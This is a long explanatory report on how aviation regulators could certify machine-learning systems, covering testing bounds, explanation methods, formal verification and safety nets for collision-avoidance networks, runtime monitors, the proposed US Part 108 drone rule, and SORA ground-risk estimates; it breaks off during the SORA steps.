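Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every image exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Engineers usually also list the ways each part could fail, but the FAA warns that they may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

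Some of the conventional process still works. If the network doesn't change after training, the same input always gives the same output, and the code that runs it is ordinary software. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that the version on the aircraft is as good as the one the engineers trained. Suppose a network's height estimates from images must be within 50 feet of the true height, and its worst error in testing was 45 feet. The onboard version passes the same tests if its estimates never differ from the original's by more than 5 feet. This check catches problems caused by rounding or different hardware, but it can't show that the original network was right about images outside the tests.

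### How much testing would be enough?

A company could try to do without tracing and simply fly the aircraft until everyone was satisfied. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

T = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

The table applies this formula to the FAA's tolerable failure rates for large aeroplanes.

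| Class of failure | DO-178C level | Tolerable rate per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if nothing goes wrong during the tests. A single failure would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The figures also hold only if testers notice every failure, the test flights match conditions in service, and nobody changes the system. Strictly, engineers who retrained the network would have to start testing again. Amazon's 1,070 hours of MK30 test flights would support only a claim of less than one failure in about 360 hours, even if there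 had been no failures.

Simulators can accumulate hours much faster, but those hours count only if the simulated sensors, weather and traffic are realistic. Simulators also won't include rare situations that nobody has thought of. Testing alone can therefore be enough evidence when a failure would have minor or perhaps major effects, but not when it would kill people.

### Explanation methods

One response is to investigate why the network produces its answers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Another method, SHAP, uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Such methods might show that the landing network relies on the painted marker in the middle to identify clear ground and gives little weight to people standing beside it. Engineers who looked only at accuracy scores could miss this, because most of their photographs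 of landing markers might have nobody in them.

The explanation can also be wrong. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are enthusiastic about these methods but warn that an explanation produced after the fact can create a false sense of understanding. They want researchers to test whether explanations are stable and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what influenced the output. If a map attributes the network's decision not to land to a person in the image, engineers can erase the person and run the network again. If the decision stays the same, the map was at best incomplete.

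Even a faithful explanation covers only one decision. A thousand explanations would show that the network used sensible evidence each time, but not what it would do in conditions they didn't cover, such as flying over snow. Explanation methods are useful for finding faults, but they can't show that no faults remain.

### Proving properties of collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of samples, so it can cover every input within a range. Researchers have often tried it on neural-network versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system intended to replace the one that now tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A version for drones, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns.

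The original ACAS X uses a table of scores rather than a neural network. Its designers calculated a score for each possible instruction in each situation, and the system chooses the highest-scoring instruction. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 gigabytes, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but it sometimes gives a different answer, and a wrong answer could turn two aircraft towards each other.

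Christensen and colleagues describe how other researchers used the tool Reluplex to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One such property might be that the network always advises a turn when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Reluplex treats the network as a set of equations and searches for any input that would break the property. If no such input exists, the property holds throughout the range of inputs, including cases no tester would have tried.

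However, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a later comparison of verification tools found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks. A proof also covers only the properties the engineers wrote down, so the network could satisfy all ten and still give terrible advice in a situation that none of them mentioned. For the landing camera, engineers would struggle to write the property, because no equation defines every image that contains a person.

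### The 2026 safety net study

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center checked every entry in the table, so they did not need to choose properties. They trained networks to reproduce the table, compared each network's answers with the table's, and stored the correct answer wherever the two differed. The system first looks for a correction in this stored "safety net" and uses the network only if it finds none.

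The study used HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers, each with 100 nodes | 3 | 5 |
| Average share of situations the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
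| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers trained the networks on the whole table and kept nothing back for testing, because the table contained every situation the system would consider and they wanted the networks to memorise it. This would normally be a serious mistake, since a network can memorise its training data and then do badly on anything new. The VCAS networks were still wrong in about 810,000 situations, but with the corrections the system agreed with the table in all of them. On a desktop workstation it answered in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on average, and ACAS X updates its advice only about once a second.

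So the researchers could guarantee the system's answers without explaining any of its weights. But the guarantee covers only the exact situations in the table, and the system rounds every real encounter to the nearest one. HCAS uses 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can introduce an error of up to 4.5 degrees. At the maximum range of 56,000 feet, an error that large would place the other aircraft about 4,400 feet to one side of its true position. The original table-based systems reduce this problem by interpolating between entries. An earlier safety net study proved agreement across whole regions, but only with both speeds fixed and for a single value of the time to closest approach.

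HCAS is also much simpler than the real system. In HCAS, for example, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu table would contain about 1.2 billion situations, and they present their results as a demonstration of the method. The method can't detect mistakes in the table itself.

A more basic limit of a safety net is that it needs a complete list of right answers. Even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions. Nobody could list the right answer for each, so a safety net can't check the network that looks for people on the ground.

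### Statistical evidence within a defined domain

Companies mostly have to rely on samples for systems that use cameras. Pai gives the example of a system that warns the crew when an aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. A network examines each image separately, and another part of the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of 12 successive images. Missing a sign counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out of the window. The safety assessment allows the trained component to fail on 2 flights in 10,000, assuming an average of two signs per flight.

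Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the system needs six detections out of 12. If the misses are independent, the system overlooks one sign in 20,000, or about one per 10,000 flights, which is half the limit. But successive images look almost the same. If snow covers one sign in 1,000, the network may miss it in all 12 images, and the system would then overlook about 20 signs in 10,000 flights, which is ten times the limit.

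Pai points out that a fixed network is always wrong about the same inputs, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur. A rate measured at airports in Arizona might be useless in Norway, so statistical evidence applies only within the operational design domain that the engineers sampled.

Testers would need about 15,000 flights without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the system met the limit of 2 in 10,000. They could probably do this with recorded video, but only because the failure is minor. Theoretical bounds on how badly a network can perform on new data might in principle reduce the testing needed, but according to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges that these bounds are usually too loose to be much use for large networks.

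### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and try to prevent its mistakes from causing harm. In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified monitor hands control to a backup system before the aircraft reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted airspace. If it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. It covers another 10 metres if the backup takes half a second to react, and its position estimate may be off by 5 metres. The monitor should therefore take control 65 metres from the edge, whatever the network commands. Engineers can trace the monitor's few lines of code to requirements in the usual way.

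In its roadmap, the FAA asks whether the designers built the monitor's model correctly, how confident they are that the backup will keep the aircraft safe, and why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer to the last question is that the backup is safe but not very useful, because a drone can't deliver parcels if it stops and hovers. The other two questions are harder to answer, because a strong tailwind could increase the stopping distance and a large satellite navigation error could give both the monitor and the network the wrong position. Some aircraft also have no simple safe action. For example, an air taxi flying on its wings can't stop in mid-air.

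The monitor also needs a simple condition to check. It can calculate the distance to a boundary, but detecting a child in the landing area would require a trained perception system, which would raise the same approval problem as the system being monitored.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's roadmap does not choose one of these methods. The agency wants to use existing aviation rules wherever they are adequate and to gain experience with low-risk systems first. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops learning once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A company can assess a learned system, and each update to it, before anyone uses it. A learning system could get worse after approval, so the FAA treats these systems as a research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification.

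For learned systems, the FAA and NASA are exploring a framework called Overarching Properties. A company would have to argue that it has defined the right behaviour (intent), that the system behaves as defined (correctness), and that anything else the system does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the greatest challenge for AI, which makes sense because nobody can list everything else a network might do.

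The FAA has worked with companies one project at a time. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing a slower calculation. The function is at Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results.

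The roadmap scheduled two draft policies for late 2024 and the first position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026. Their status is unclear, but none was open for comment on 28 September 2026, when the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates verification methods, but it is a research report on work that ended in 2024, not official guidance.

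### Differences from EASA and the joint standard

EASA expects explanations suited to users, engineers and investigators, while the FAA's roadmap mentions explainability only as a subject for research. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the roadmap as requiring AI decisions that people can understand or oversee, but its wording is less demanding. The FAA wants pilots to understand the automation's modes, how it works and how it can malfunction. It also makes the designer responsible for showing that the system is safe. In meetings with industry, it has asked for measurable properties of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much a small change in the input affects the output.

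In practice, the two agencies are closer than this suggests. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, when nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures rather than automatically refusing approval. EASA will not initially accept learned components at Levels A or B, however well a company can explain them.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working since 2019 on a standard that both agencies could accept (ARP6983 to SAE, ED-324 to EUROCAE). According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first version will cover only systems that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, up to Level C. It therefore couldn't support approval of the ACAS X networks if a wrong instruction counted as a hazardous or catastrophic failure. It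 also leaves out human factors, so it won't specify what a pilot needs to know.

The first ballot on SAE's standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* reports that the target has since slipped to December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried about the timing, while the FAA thought the draft focused too much on how companies develop a network and not enough on how well the finished network works. The FAA's concern is reasonable, because a company could follow a careful process and still produce a bad network.

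### When does safety require an explanation?

Authorities license pilots on the basis of training and tests, although nobody can trace a pilot's decisions to particular brain cells. But the FAA warns against treating AI like a person, partly because its malfunctions differ from a human's. An examiner who watches a pilot land well can assume that a new billboard beside the runway won't confuse the pilot. Engineers can't assume this about a neural network, so they need more evidence than a licensing test provides, but that evidence doesn't have to explain the network's decisions.

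One contributor to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how they built it. Such verification is enough when they can check every answer, as with HCAS, when a monitor can enforce a simple limit and safely end the flight, or when the failure is minor enough to measure by testing.

Explanations matter more for safety when a person has to decide whether to overrule the system and has time to do so. They also matter after a failure, because engineers need to know what caused the mistake before they can tell whether they have fixed it. For example, if a drone lands on someone and engineers retrain the network with more photographs of people, the new network might recognise that person in that coat but still miss others in similar light.

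The hardest case is something like an air taxi whose neural network uses camera images to choose an emergency landing site in a city. A mistake could kill several people, there is no complete table of right answers, a simple monitor can't recognise a crowd, and testing would take centuries. Requiring an explanation wouldn't solve these problems, because the explanation might not reflect how the network made its choice and would cover only one landing. For now, an authority should probably refuse to let such a system act alone. The company could give the network a smaller job, such as ranking landing sites that people have surveyed and closed to the public, and use conventional software to reject any site not on the list.

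## How would the proposed US drone rule replace the licensed pilot?

Under the proposed US rule for routine BVLOS flights, a company, two of its employees, the drone's software and a data service would share the pilot's job. Neither employee would need a pilot certificate. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed the rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, together with Part 146, a companion rule for the data services. The agencies wanted to create a "predictable and clear pathway for safe, routine, and scalable" drone operations (FAA and TSA, 2025). The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026.

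### Which flights it would cover

Drones could fly up to 400 feet above the ground from sites with controlled access, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. They could deliver parcels, work on farms, survey land, help emergency services or fly for recreation. They could not carry people, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) points out, so air taxis would need other rules.

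Part 108 would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load, which is 24 times the limit under Part 107. Until 2025, this was also the weight limit for two-seat light-sport aeroplanes flying from land, according to Duquette's *Clear Words, Safer Skies*.

A company would need the FAA's approval for each area where it wanted to fly. It would have to give the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, and the places for take-off, landing and loading. Drones could fly over people but not over large outdoor gatherings such as concerts, and the restrictions would increase with population density.

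The company would also need either a permit or a certificate. Permits would be for lower-risk operations, with limits on fleet size and drone weight, and the FAA could issue them quickly. Companies with larger, faster or more numerous drones would need a certificate. The FAA would examine their plans more thoroughly and supervise them more closely afterwards. These companies would also need a training programme and a safety management system, an organised way to find hazards, deal with them and check that the remedies work.

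### Who would take over the pilot's duties

The table shows where the main parts of a remote pilot's job would go under the FAA's proposal.

| Pilot's duty | Who or what would do it under Part 108 |
|---|---|
| Final authority over safety | The operations supervisor |
| Watching flights and intervening | The flight coordinator |
| Checking airspace restrictions and hazards | The operating company |
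| Avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position | The drone's software |
| Keeping drones away from each other | The data service provider, together with the drone's software |
| Making sure the drone is fit to fly | The manufacturer for the design, and the company for maintenance |

The FAA describes the operations supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. US law describes a pilot in command in almost the same words. But a pilot has authority over one flight at a time and knows what is happening on it. A supervisor whose company makes 500 deliveries a day can't consider each one, and would mostly exercise authority by setting rules in advance, such as how much wind should stop deliveries.

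The supervisor would also be part of the company's management. If a flight coordinator wanted to cancel a delivery because of bad weather and the supervisor disagreed, the supervisor's decision would presumably stand. A good safety management system would reduce this problem by giving coordinators a way to report such disagreements, but it would not give them a pilot's authority to refuse a flight.

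Data service providers would check drones' flight plans for conflicts before take-off, a job that barely exists for pilots who keep their drones in sight. In this process, called strategic deconfliction, the company would send its planned route and times to the provider, which would compare them with other drones' plans. If two drones would be in the same place at the same time, one would have to wait or take another route. During the flight, the provider could also check that each drone was following its plan, which Crowell & Moring calls conformance monitoring.

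*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from AUVSI, the main US drone industry association, describes Part 146 as a certification system for these providers. The FAA would test their services against industry standards before approving them. A company could also be its own provider, which might be cheaper but would remove an independent check. If the same team wrote the route-planning and conflict-detection software, one mistake could affect both.

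### Simple commands instead of hand flying

The coordinator would control the drone through what the FAA calls simplified user interaction. The drone would accept simple commands, such as a new heading, but nobody could fly it by hand with a stick and throttle.

A pilot who turns a drone by hand tilts it, watches the result and keeps correcting. A coordinator would only choose the new heading, and the software would work out how far to tilt the drone, allow for the wind and stop the turn at the right moment. This makes delays less dangerous. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres if half a second passes between an event in front of the camera and the pilot's correction reaching the drone. That is a serious problem for a pilot steering around a crane by hand, but not for a coordinator who orders the turn well before the drone reaches the crane.

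Simple commands also protect the drone from clumsy flying, such as the nose-up inputs that stalled Air France Flight 447. But they depend on software that may be using wrong data. Suppose a faulty compass makes a drone drift towards a block of flats. If the coordinator orders a new heading, the software will use the same compass to follow it. A pilot with clear video and direct control might be able to steer away. In the Malaysia Airlines incident near Perth, the pilot disconnected the autopilot for a similar reason. A manufacturer that removes this option needs good evidence that the drone can detect bad sensor data and land safely without it.

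Simplified user interaction helps explain why the FAA would not require a pilot certificate, since there is little point in testing skills that the drone won't let anyone use. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes a broader change, from certifying individuals to holding the company accountable for its staff's qualifications. However, the case against a flying test is much stronger than the case against a written knowledge test, which is all Part 107 already requires, because much of what pilots learn for the written test about weather and airspace would still be useful to a flight coordinator.

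European law would treat the coordinator as a remote pilot, because the coordinator could intervene. The Law Commission saw no clear distinction between a supervisor and a pilot, but the FAA proposes to create one, mainly by limiting the commands the coordinator can give.

### Qualifications without a certificate

The company would train its staff for their roles and retrain them regularly, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule*. A flight coordinator would need five hours on the type of drone they supervise, according to DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108*. Pilot Institute explains that operations supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise.

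The TSA would check both groups more strictly. It could compare their names with a watchlist, check their immigration status, and use their fingerprints to look for a criminal record. The government would investigate whether a coordinator was a security risk, but the company would decide whether the coordinator was competent.

Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, objects that supervisors and coordinators would only have to be "familiar" with airspace and flight restrictions, with no standard for proving it. Dispatchers, who help control airline flights from the ground, need formal training and must pass written and practical tests. Duquette wants the FAA to certify drone coordinators similarly and require new training every 12 months.

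Dispatchers are a good comparison because the FAA licenses them for operational work without requiring them to learn to fly. The FAA can also suspend a reckless pilot's certificate, so the pilot can't simply find the same job elsewhere. An uncertified coordinator dismissed for ignoring alarms might start work at another company the following week. The FAA could act against the first company, whose records would identify the coordinator, but the second company might never see those records.

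A general exam would not show whether someone could use a particular company's screens and alarms. Wing's pilots were all qualified, but several missed a change in the weather report during their simulator trial. Five hours of practice with realistic failures might prevent more accidents than a written test. A short exam combined with good practical training would be better than either alone, and the exam would cost little compared with the drones.

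### One coordinator, many drones

The FAA describes the supervisor and coordinator as posts for "certified operators", which could mean that companies with only a permit would not need them. Pilot Institute reads the proposal as requiring every approved operator to fill both posts. Some small operators apparently read it the same way, since they asked the FAA to exempt simple flights from the requirement.

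The stricter interpretation is probably closer to what the FAA intended. Operators would have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, which would make little sense if nobody had to be assigned. But an assigned coordinator may not be watching the flight, since one person could be responsible for 40 drones and look at any one of them only when an alarm sounded.

The FAA's summary gives no maximum number of drones per coordinator. A company that wanted to fly several drones would propose a ratio, and the FAA would accept or reject it case by case. The ratio would have to stay within any limit set by the manufacturer, which would write the operating limitations for each design and might specify how many people must oversee it.

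Case-by-case decisions can reflect each coordinator's duties, but they are only as good as the evidence behind them. Companies should have to include storms and network failures in that evidence.

Coordinators also need a working data link to intervene. The proposal would require "adequate" communications coverage, which Duquette considers too vague, suggesting as an example a link that is available more than 99% of the time with a delay of no more than a quarter of a second. Even at 99%, a drone could be out of contact for 36 seconds in every hour of flight, and in a fleet of 100 drones, one on average would be out of contact at any moment. This matters little if each gap lasts a second, but a single 36-second gap could cover an entire emergency. A good standard would therefore limit the length of the longest gap as well as set a minimum for overall availability.

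### Testing and records instead of explanations

The manufacturer would provide most of the evidence that a drone's automation is safe. It would test the drone against FAA-accepted industry standards and then obtain an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a traditional certificate, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Duquette complains that the FAA didn't specify who would write these standards or how they would be updated. This is a particular concern for drones that use machine learning, because the industry's main standard for AI in aviation isn't finished.

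Nothing in the FAA's summary would require a drone to explain its decisions to the coordinator or anyone else. Instead, the companies involved would keep records:

- The operator would record each flight's time, route, height, purpose and staff, as well as mechanical problems, maintenance and training.
- The manufacturer would keep test results, evidence of compliance, safety data from drones in service, and documents showing which version of the design it had built.
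- The data service provider would keep its test results and a history of changes to its software.

Operators would also report certain events to the FAA, including unplanned landings, lost control or communications, data service failures, malfunctions that send a drone into a forbidden area, and flights that cause more than $500 of damage.

If a drone drops a parcel on a parked car and the repair costs $800, the operator has to report it. An investigator could find out where the drone flew, who was on duty and what design it was. But the records listed in the FAA's summary don't include the camera image, the software's confidence in its decision or what the coordinator saw on the screen. Without these, the investigator might not be able to tell whether the camera was dirty, the model was badly trained or the coordinator ignored a warning.

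If the parcel had landed beside a child and damaged nothing, the event would have been a much more important warning than the dented car, but it would not clearly have fallen under any of the reporting categories.

EASA's draft AI rules would demand more in such a case, including information that helps the user intervene and traceable records of how the system performs. The difference probably reflects how each agency sees the coordinator's role. If the drone is meant to handle almost everything itself, the coordinator needs to know what it is doing and when to step in, but rarely why. Leaving out the reasons is reasonable when the coordinator only has to order a landing, but less so when they have to decide whether the rest of the fleet should keep flying after an unexplained failure. The FAA could fix much of this without a general duty to explain by requiring operators to keep sensor data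 and software outputs from the minutes before a reportable event.

### Operators who want a pilot in control

Many people who already fly drones beyond visual line of sight do so under Part 107 waivers, often with one pilot controlling one drone. Six drone organisations objected that Part 108 was designed for automated fleets and made no provision for these pilots. According to DroneXL, they wanted the FAA to add a separate route for low-risk flights with "a pilot in the loop", not to abandon the proposal.

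Under this option, a certified remote pilot would be responsible for each flight and could steer by hand or use a simple programmed route. The pilot would have to pass an additional exam of 40 to 60 questions and renew the qualification every two years. The pilot would also need ten hours' experience on each type of drone, twice what the FAA proposed for coordinators. There would be no operations supervisor, flight coordinator or data service. The drone would not need an airworthiness acceptance either, so pilots could keep using the drones they own.

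The coalition would limit these flights to situations where it considers the risk low:

| Type of flight | Main limits in the coalition's proposal |
|---|---|
| Slightly out of sight | No extra help up to half a mile away. From there to two miles, an observer or a detection system on the ground, and beyond that only a ground system within its tested range. |
| Farming | No higher than 50 feet |
| Close to buildings, trees or terrain | Within 200 feet of them, with a receiver for other aircraft's position broadcasts |

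The coalition's best argument is that flights at night and over people also began under waivers, and the FAA wrote them into the ordinary rules after gaining experience. The coalition says its members have flown safely for years, although DroneXL gives no accident rates. Some members also have a commercial interest in the outcome, such as Pilot Institute, which sells courses for the certificate that Part 108 would make unnecessary.

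The FAA can reply that a hand-flown drone depends on one person's skill and attention, and that the coalition would accept untested drones in return. The evidence on human monitoring doesn't resolve this dispute, because most of it concerns people who watch automation for long periods. A pilot flying a drone by hand to inspect one bridge is busy and knows what the drone is doing. The same arrangement wouldn't work for a fleet of 90 delivery drones.

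The advisory committee that the FAA set up to recommend BVLOS rules wanted to keep the licensed pilot. In March 2022, it proposed adding a BVLOS rating to the remote pilot certificate. It also recommended operating certificates for companies, a system for approving third-party data services, and manufacturers' declarations that their drones met agreed standards. The FAA kept versions of these last three ideas but dropped the rating, which the coalition's extra exam would largely bring back.

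The FAA could use both systems, letting a certified pilot fly one drone by hand at low height near a structure and requiring tested automation when one person oversees many drones or flies far from any structure. The hardest part would be deciding what equipment a hand-flown drone needs for when it loses its link and the pilot can no longer control it.

### Who gives way

Today a small drone must give way to every crewed aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this in some places if the crewed aircraft doesn't broadcast its position through ADS-B Out or another approved device. The table combines the right-of-way rules with the proposed detection requirements, both from the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for more comments. Class B and C airspace surrounds busy airports, and Category 5 is the FAA's highest class of population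 density.

| Crewed aircraft | Who would give way | Must the drone be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting, anywhere | The drone | Depends on the location |
| Not broadcasting, in Class B or C airspace | The drone | Yes |
| Not broadcasting, over a Category 5 area | The drone | Yes |
| Not broadcasting, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport elsewhere | The drone | No |
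| Not broadcasting, anywhere else | The crewed aircraft | No |

In the last case, a drone might not detect the other aircraft. The FAA's approach has some logic, since a drone can't avoid something it can't detect. But it would leave collision avoidance to a pilot who may not be able to see the drone. At a distance of one nautical mile, a drone two metres across looks about an eighth as wide as the full Moon. If the drone and a crop-spraying aeroplane fly towards each other from that distance at 60 and 120 knots, they will meet in 20 seconds. The pilot also has to look out for power lines and trees.

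If neither the drone nor the data service detected the aeroplane, it would not appear on the flight coordinator's screen. The coordinator would be overseeing the flight without the information needed to prevent the collision.

The problem in the fourth row is different, because the drone would have to give way to an aircraft it might be unable to detect, so the company would need to plan routes well clear of small airfields. The FAA would also prohibit drones from interfering with traffic at airports and heliports, which should help.

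The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the principle that priority depends on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wants BVLOS drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that do not broadcast, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The National Agricultural Aviation Association warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Its members spray crops at heights where the drones would fly.

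Supporters of broadcasting argue that it is the only practical way to prevent collisions. Some commenters told the FAA that technology for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast was too expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its safety value. Many liked cheap, portable transmitters. A smaller group said drone companies should bear more of the cost because they are the newcomers. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out on crewed aircraft below 500 feet but worried about the expense.

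The drone operators' coalition doesn't fully agree with either side. It proposes that hand-flown drones always give way to crewed aircraft. DroneXL noted that a balloon can't get out of the way of a 100-mph delivery drone, and suggested that the FAA help pay for portable transmitters for gliders, balloons and paramotors.

The idea of giving drones priority also came from the 2022 committee. It recommended that low-flying drones have priority over aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and over all crewed aircraft when the drone is within 100 feet of a structure, where few aeroplanes fly. The coalition asked for 200 feet and pointed out that New Zealand allows about 330.

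Portable transmitters would help a great deal, but they can fail. A pilot unaware that the device had stopped working would still expect drones to give way, while the drones would treat the aeroplane as silent or not detect it at all. The FAA asked whether the devices could warn users of a fault. A right-of-way rule mainly determines who is at fault after a collision. To prevent one, at least one aircraft has to detect the other in time, so AOPA's demand makes sense wherever silent aircraft regularly fly low. Where they almost never do, cheap transmitters might prevent more collisions for the same money.

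### A missed deadline

In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a BVLOS rule and another 16 months to finish it. The FAA published the proposal almost 11 months late, which moved the second deadline to 7 December 2026.

The first comment period ended on 6 October 2025. The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed the right of way. It met drone manufacturers and industry associations on 6 January 2026, and on 28 January it reopened the consultation for 14 days. This time it asked only about position-broadcasting devices and related right-of-way questions, such as which devices were available, whether they allowed anonymity and whether existing standards would suit them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed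 aircraft, according to Ryan.

The final rule went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs for review on 10 July 2026. Ryan reported that it was still there on the morning of 8 December, the day after the deadline. AUVSI urged the government to publish Parts 108 and 146, and asked for clear arrangements for companies that already hold waivers. AOPA had wanted the FAA to publish a revised proposal and take comments on it first.

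The final rule may differ from the 2025 proposal, especially on which aircraft must give way, because the FAA asked for more evidence on that question. It did not ask again about pilot certificates or hand flying, and said it would disregard new comments on subjects it had not asked about. Any change to those parts would therefore have to rely mainly on comments from 2025.

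## Why do regulators allow BVLOS flight in some areas and not others?

Regulators can accept weaker evidence about a drone's decisions if they limit where it flies. A drone that wrongly shuts down its motors over a wheat field will probably destroy only itself and some of the crop. The same mistake over a school playground could kill a child, so the operator has to prove much more about the drone, its software and its staff before flying there.

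### Estimating the risk to people below

A simple formula gives the risk to people on the ground:

expected deaths per flight hour = crashes per hour × area struck × people per unit of area × chance that a struck person dies.

Suppose a delivery drone crashes once every 10,000 hours, strikes an area of 10 square metres and kills 30% of the people it hits. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, or 0.00005 per square metre, the result is:

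(1 ÷ 10,000) × 10 × 0.00005 × 0.3 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

That is about 1.5 deaths per 100 million hours. Over a suburb with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the rate is 1.5 deaths per million hours. SORA, the main international method for assessing drone flights, sets a target of less than one death per million flight hours. The farmland flight easily meets this target, and the suburban flight narrowly misses it.

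Rearranging the formula gives the highest crash rate that still meets the target. The drone could crash once every 150 hours over the farmland, but only once every 15,000 hours over the suburb. To show with 95% confidence that the drone meets these limits by flight testing alone, the company would need about 450 hours without a crash for the farmland and 45,000 for the suburb. Amazon's 1,070 hours of MK30 test flights would have been enough for the farmland if none had ended in a crash.

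The formula counts a crash caused by a broken motor the same as one caused by a neural network's bad choice. An operator can therefore satisfy it without explaining the network's choices if the crash rate is low enough.

The area struck in a crash is hard to estimate because it depends on how the aircraft comes down. A winged aircraft can come down at a shallow angle and slide, while one that drops vertically hits a smaller area. According to EASA, SORA assumes a fixed-wing crash because the larger area gives a more cautious result.

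### SORA, step by step

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from national aviation authorities, publishes the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The current version, 2.5, is JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), which employees of delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline helped to write. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adopted this version for the EU's specific category, with the same targets.

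The target for deaths on the ground covers only people not involved in the flight. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for avoiding other aircraft, and fewer than one per billion where controllers separate the traffic.

In the first of SORA's ten steps, the operator describes the flight and draws its boundaries. The operator marks a margin around the planned route, where the crew can correct an error, and a ground buffer around that margin, where the drone should come down if the correction fails.

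Step 2 gives the flight a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and the most crowded part of the area. In step 3, the operator can lower the class by taking precautions, and each one-point reduction corresponds to roughly a 90% cut in risk. The class drops by one point if the drone is too light to break through an ordinary roof, because people indoors have shelter. A parachute can lower it by one or two points, depending on how well it works and how good the evidence is.

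Steps 4 to 6 deal with other aircraft. The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to d, where encounters are most likely. An operator can lower the class by flying when or where there is less air traffic. Detect-and-avoid equipment has to address the remaining risk, and the requirements rise from none in class a to high in class d. In class b, the drone might only have to descend quickly to a height where no crewed aircraft would fly.

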